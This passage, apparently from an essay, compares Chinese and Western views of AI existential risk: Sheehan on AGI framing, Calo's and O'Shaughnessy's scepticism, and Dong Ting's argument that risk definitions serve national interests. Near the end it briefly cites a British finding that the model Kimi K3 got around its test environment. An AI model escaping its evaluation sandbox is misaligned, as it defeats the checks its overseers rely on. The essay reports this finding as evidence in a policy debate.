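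Matt Sheehan gave Thompson a simpler explanation that deals directly with superintelligence. He said people in the United States have always seen AI in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), so they take every accident and every solved mathematical problem as a sign of whether it is close. Xi sees AI as something that improves many industries. China's leaders judge new evidence without AGI in mind, and people who don't expect AGI have little reason to worry about what it might do.

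If this explanation is right, Chinese concern should also grow as Chinese companies aim for AGI, and more of them now do. A leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026 showed that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, is devoted to building it. Officials did say more about loss of control in these years, though the accident at OpenAI may have contributed. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economic research centre, told Thompson that the companies themselves have stayed quiet partly because they see themselves as fast followers and think they can build on the Americans' safety work. They can do so only as long as the Americans do that work and share it.

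### Western sceptics

Many Westerners dismissed Hawking and Musk too. Song-Chun Zhu complained about a physicist who had never studied AI. Some months earlier, in August, The Irish Times (2017) had reported nearly the same complaint from Ryan Calo, an American expert on robot and computer law. Calo wrote that nothing in the current literature suggested AI could fully model the intelligence of "a lower mammal", let alone a human, and that claims of an apocalypse came almost exclusively from people like Musk, Hawking and Bostrom, who had "no formal training in the field".

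The argument that only AI researchers may judge AI is no better when made in English. Stuart Russell, who also warned about AI, had plenty of formal training, and the rule would exclude Calo, who is a lawyer. Zhu and Calo came from different philosophical traditions and did not write under the same censorship, so neither factor explains why they both made this argument. They were both answering a famous physicist and a billionaire, whose lack of qualifications in AI was the easiest thing to attack.

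Others argued that talk of extinction was a distraction. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, accepts that nobody can prove or disprove that superintelligence will come. But he argues that politicians have limited time and money, and that companies benefit when politicians spend them on imaginary systems. He points to the promises that leading AI companies made to the White House that year. These applied only to models more powerful than any that existed, so the companies largely didn't have to answer for the products they were already selling.

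His point about the White House promises is strong and doesn't depend on superintelligence being far off, but some of his evidence about the technology is now out of date. He wrote that huge investments in self-driving cars had yet to pay off. Two and a half years later, the cars were carrying passengers in more than a dozen Chinese cities.

O'Shaughnessy's position resembles Kai-Fu Lee's in 2017 and, in one respect, Chen Yixin's in 2026, since all three put present harms ahead of superintelligence. But they differ on which harms matter. O'Shaughnessy worries about privacy, fairness and civil rights, and wants governments to involve civil society groups in their decisions. Chen worries about rumours that could divide society and weaken the Party. A Chinese official and an American civil rights campaigner might therefore both call extinction talk a distraction from present dangers, and each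 might count the other among those dangers.

### Risk as rivalry

Dong Ting, of Tsinghua University's security institute CISS, doubts that anyone's definition of the danger is neutral. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, starts from a speech by Geoffrey Hinton in Shanghai that July, in which he warned that AI might surpass humanity and threaten its survival. Scientists and policymakers from rival countries nodded gravely. At such conferences, Dong writes, they sign declarations and then go back to competing. Dong explains this as follows:

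1. If the threat were truly existential, the wish to survive should have united them.
2. Anyone can measure the blast and fallout of a nuclear weapon, and climate change has its own indicators. Nobody can prove to everyone whether AI's greatest risk is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligence.
3. Countries can therefore choose the definition that suits them. Americans stress the most advanced models, which their own companies make. Europeans stress ethics, where they have experience as regulators. China calls AI safety a "global public good", which challenges Western dominance.
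4. Whoever gets a definition accepted as science will influence the rules, the markets and the balance of power.

Dong also applies the argument to companies and academic disciplines, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic emphasise the kinds of safety research they are good at and that economists warn about the labour market. Unlike the CCTV commentary that attacked Anthropic in 2026, Dong includes China among those with an interest. Dong says that the risks may be real however people define them, and that technical safeguards remain essential. Dong wants countries to try different ways of governing AI and learn from each other rather than wait for one global agreement.

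Events in September 2026 gave the argument some support. Six days after calling for a slowdown, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would lead evaluations of its models, and each company expected to invest at least a billion dollars over five years. Zhou concludes that whoever defines and manages risk gains the power to govern. People who deny the risk have interests too. Shortly after Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of 96.2 billion dollars, most of it from data centres, Huang hinted that others were manufacturing a problem to create demand. Chen's essay also warned against letting one country monopolise AI.

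But Dong's opening step is weak, because a failure to cooperate doesn't show that the danger is a matter of definition. In Dong's own examples, governments agreed about what nuclear weapons do and built thousands of them anyway, and measurable indicators have not stopped climate change. Each side may want everyone to stop but still be afraid of stopping alone, a prisoner's dilemma that Sheehan considers a real feature of the competition in AI.

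The history of the idea also counts against Dong's theory. Irving Good described runaway self-improvement in 1965, long before anyone thought of a race with China, and Hawking had no AI company to promote. Extinction is also not the official American definition of the risk, since the president calls that danger a hoax. Dong could answer that the companies, not the government, chose the definition. But if a warning serves Anthropic, a denial serves Nvidia, and *Qiushi*'s warning serves Chinese diplomacy, then every position serves somebody, and we cannot use the theory to tell a true warning from a false one.

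The strongest evidence against Dong would be a measurement that rivals accept from each other, as they would a measurement of a bomb's blast. The British finding that Kimi K3 got around its test environment is a start, as is OpenAI's report on its own agents. The British finding would be more convincing if a Chinese laboratory published the same result about its own model, because an admission is harder to dismiss as politics than a rival's test.
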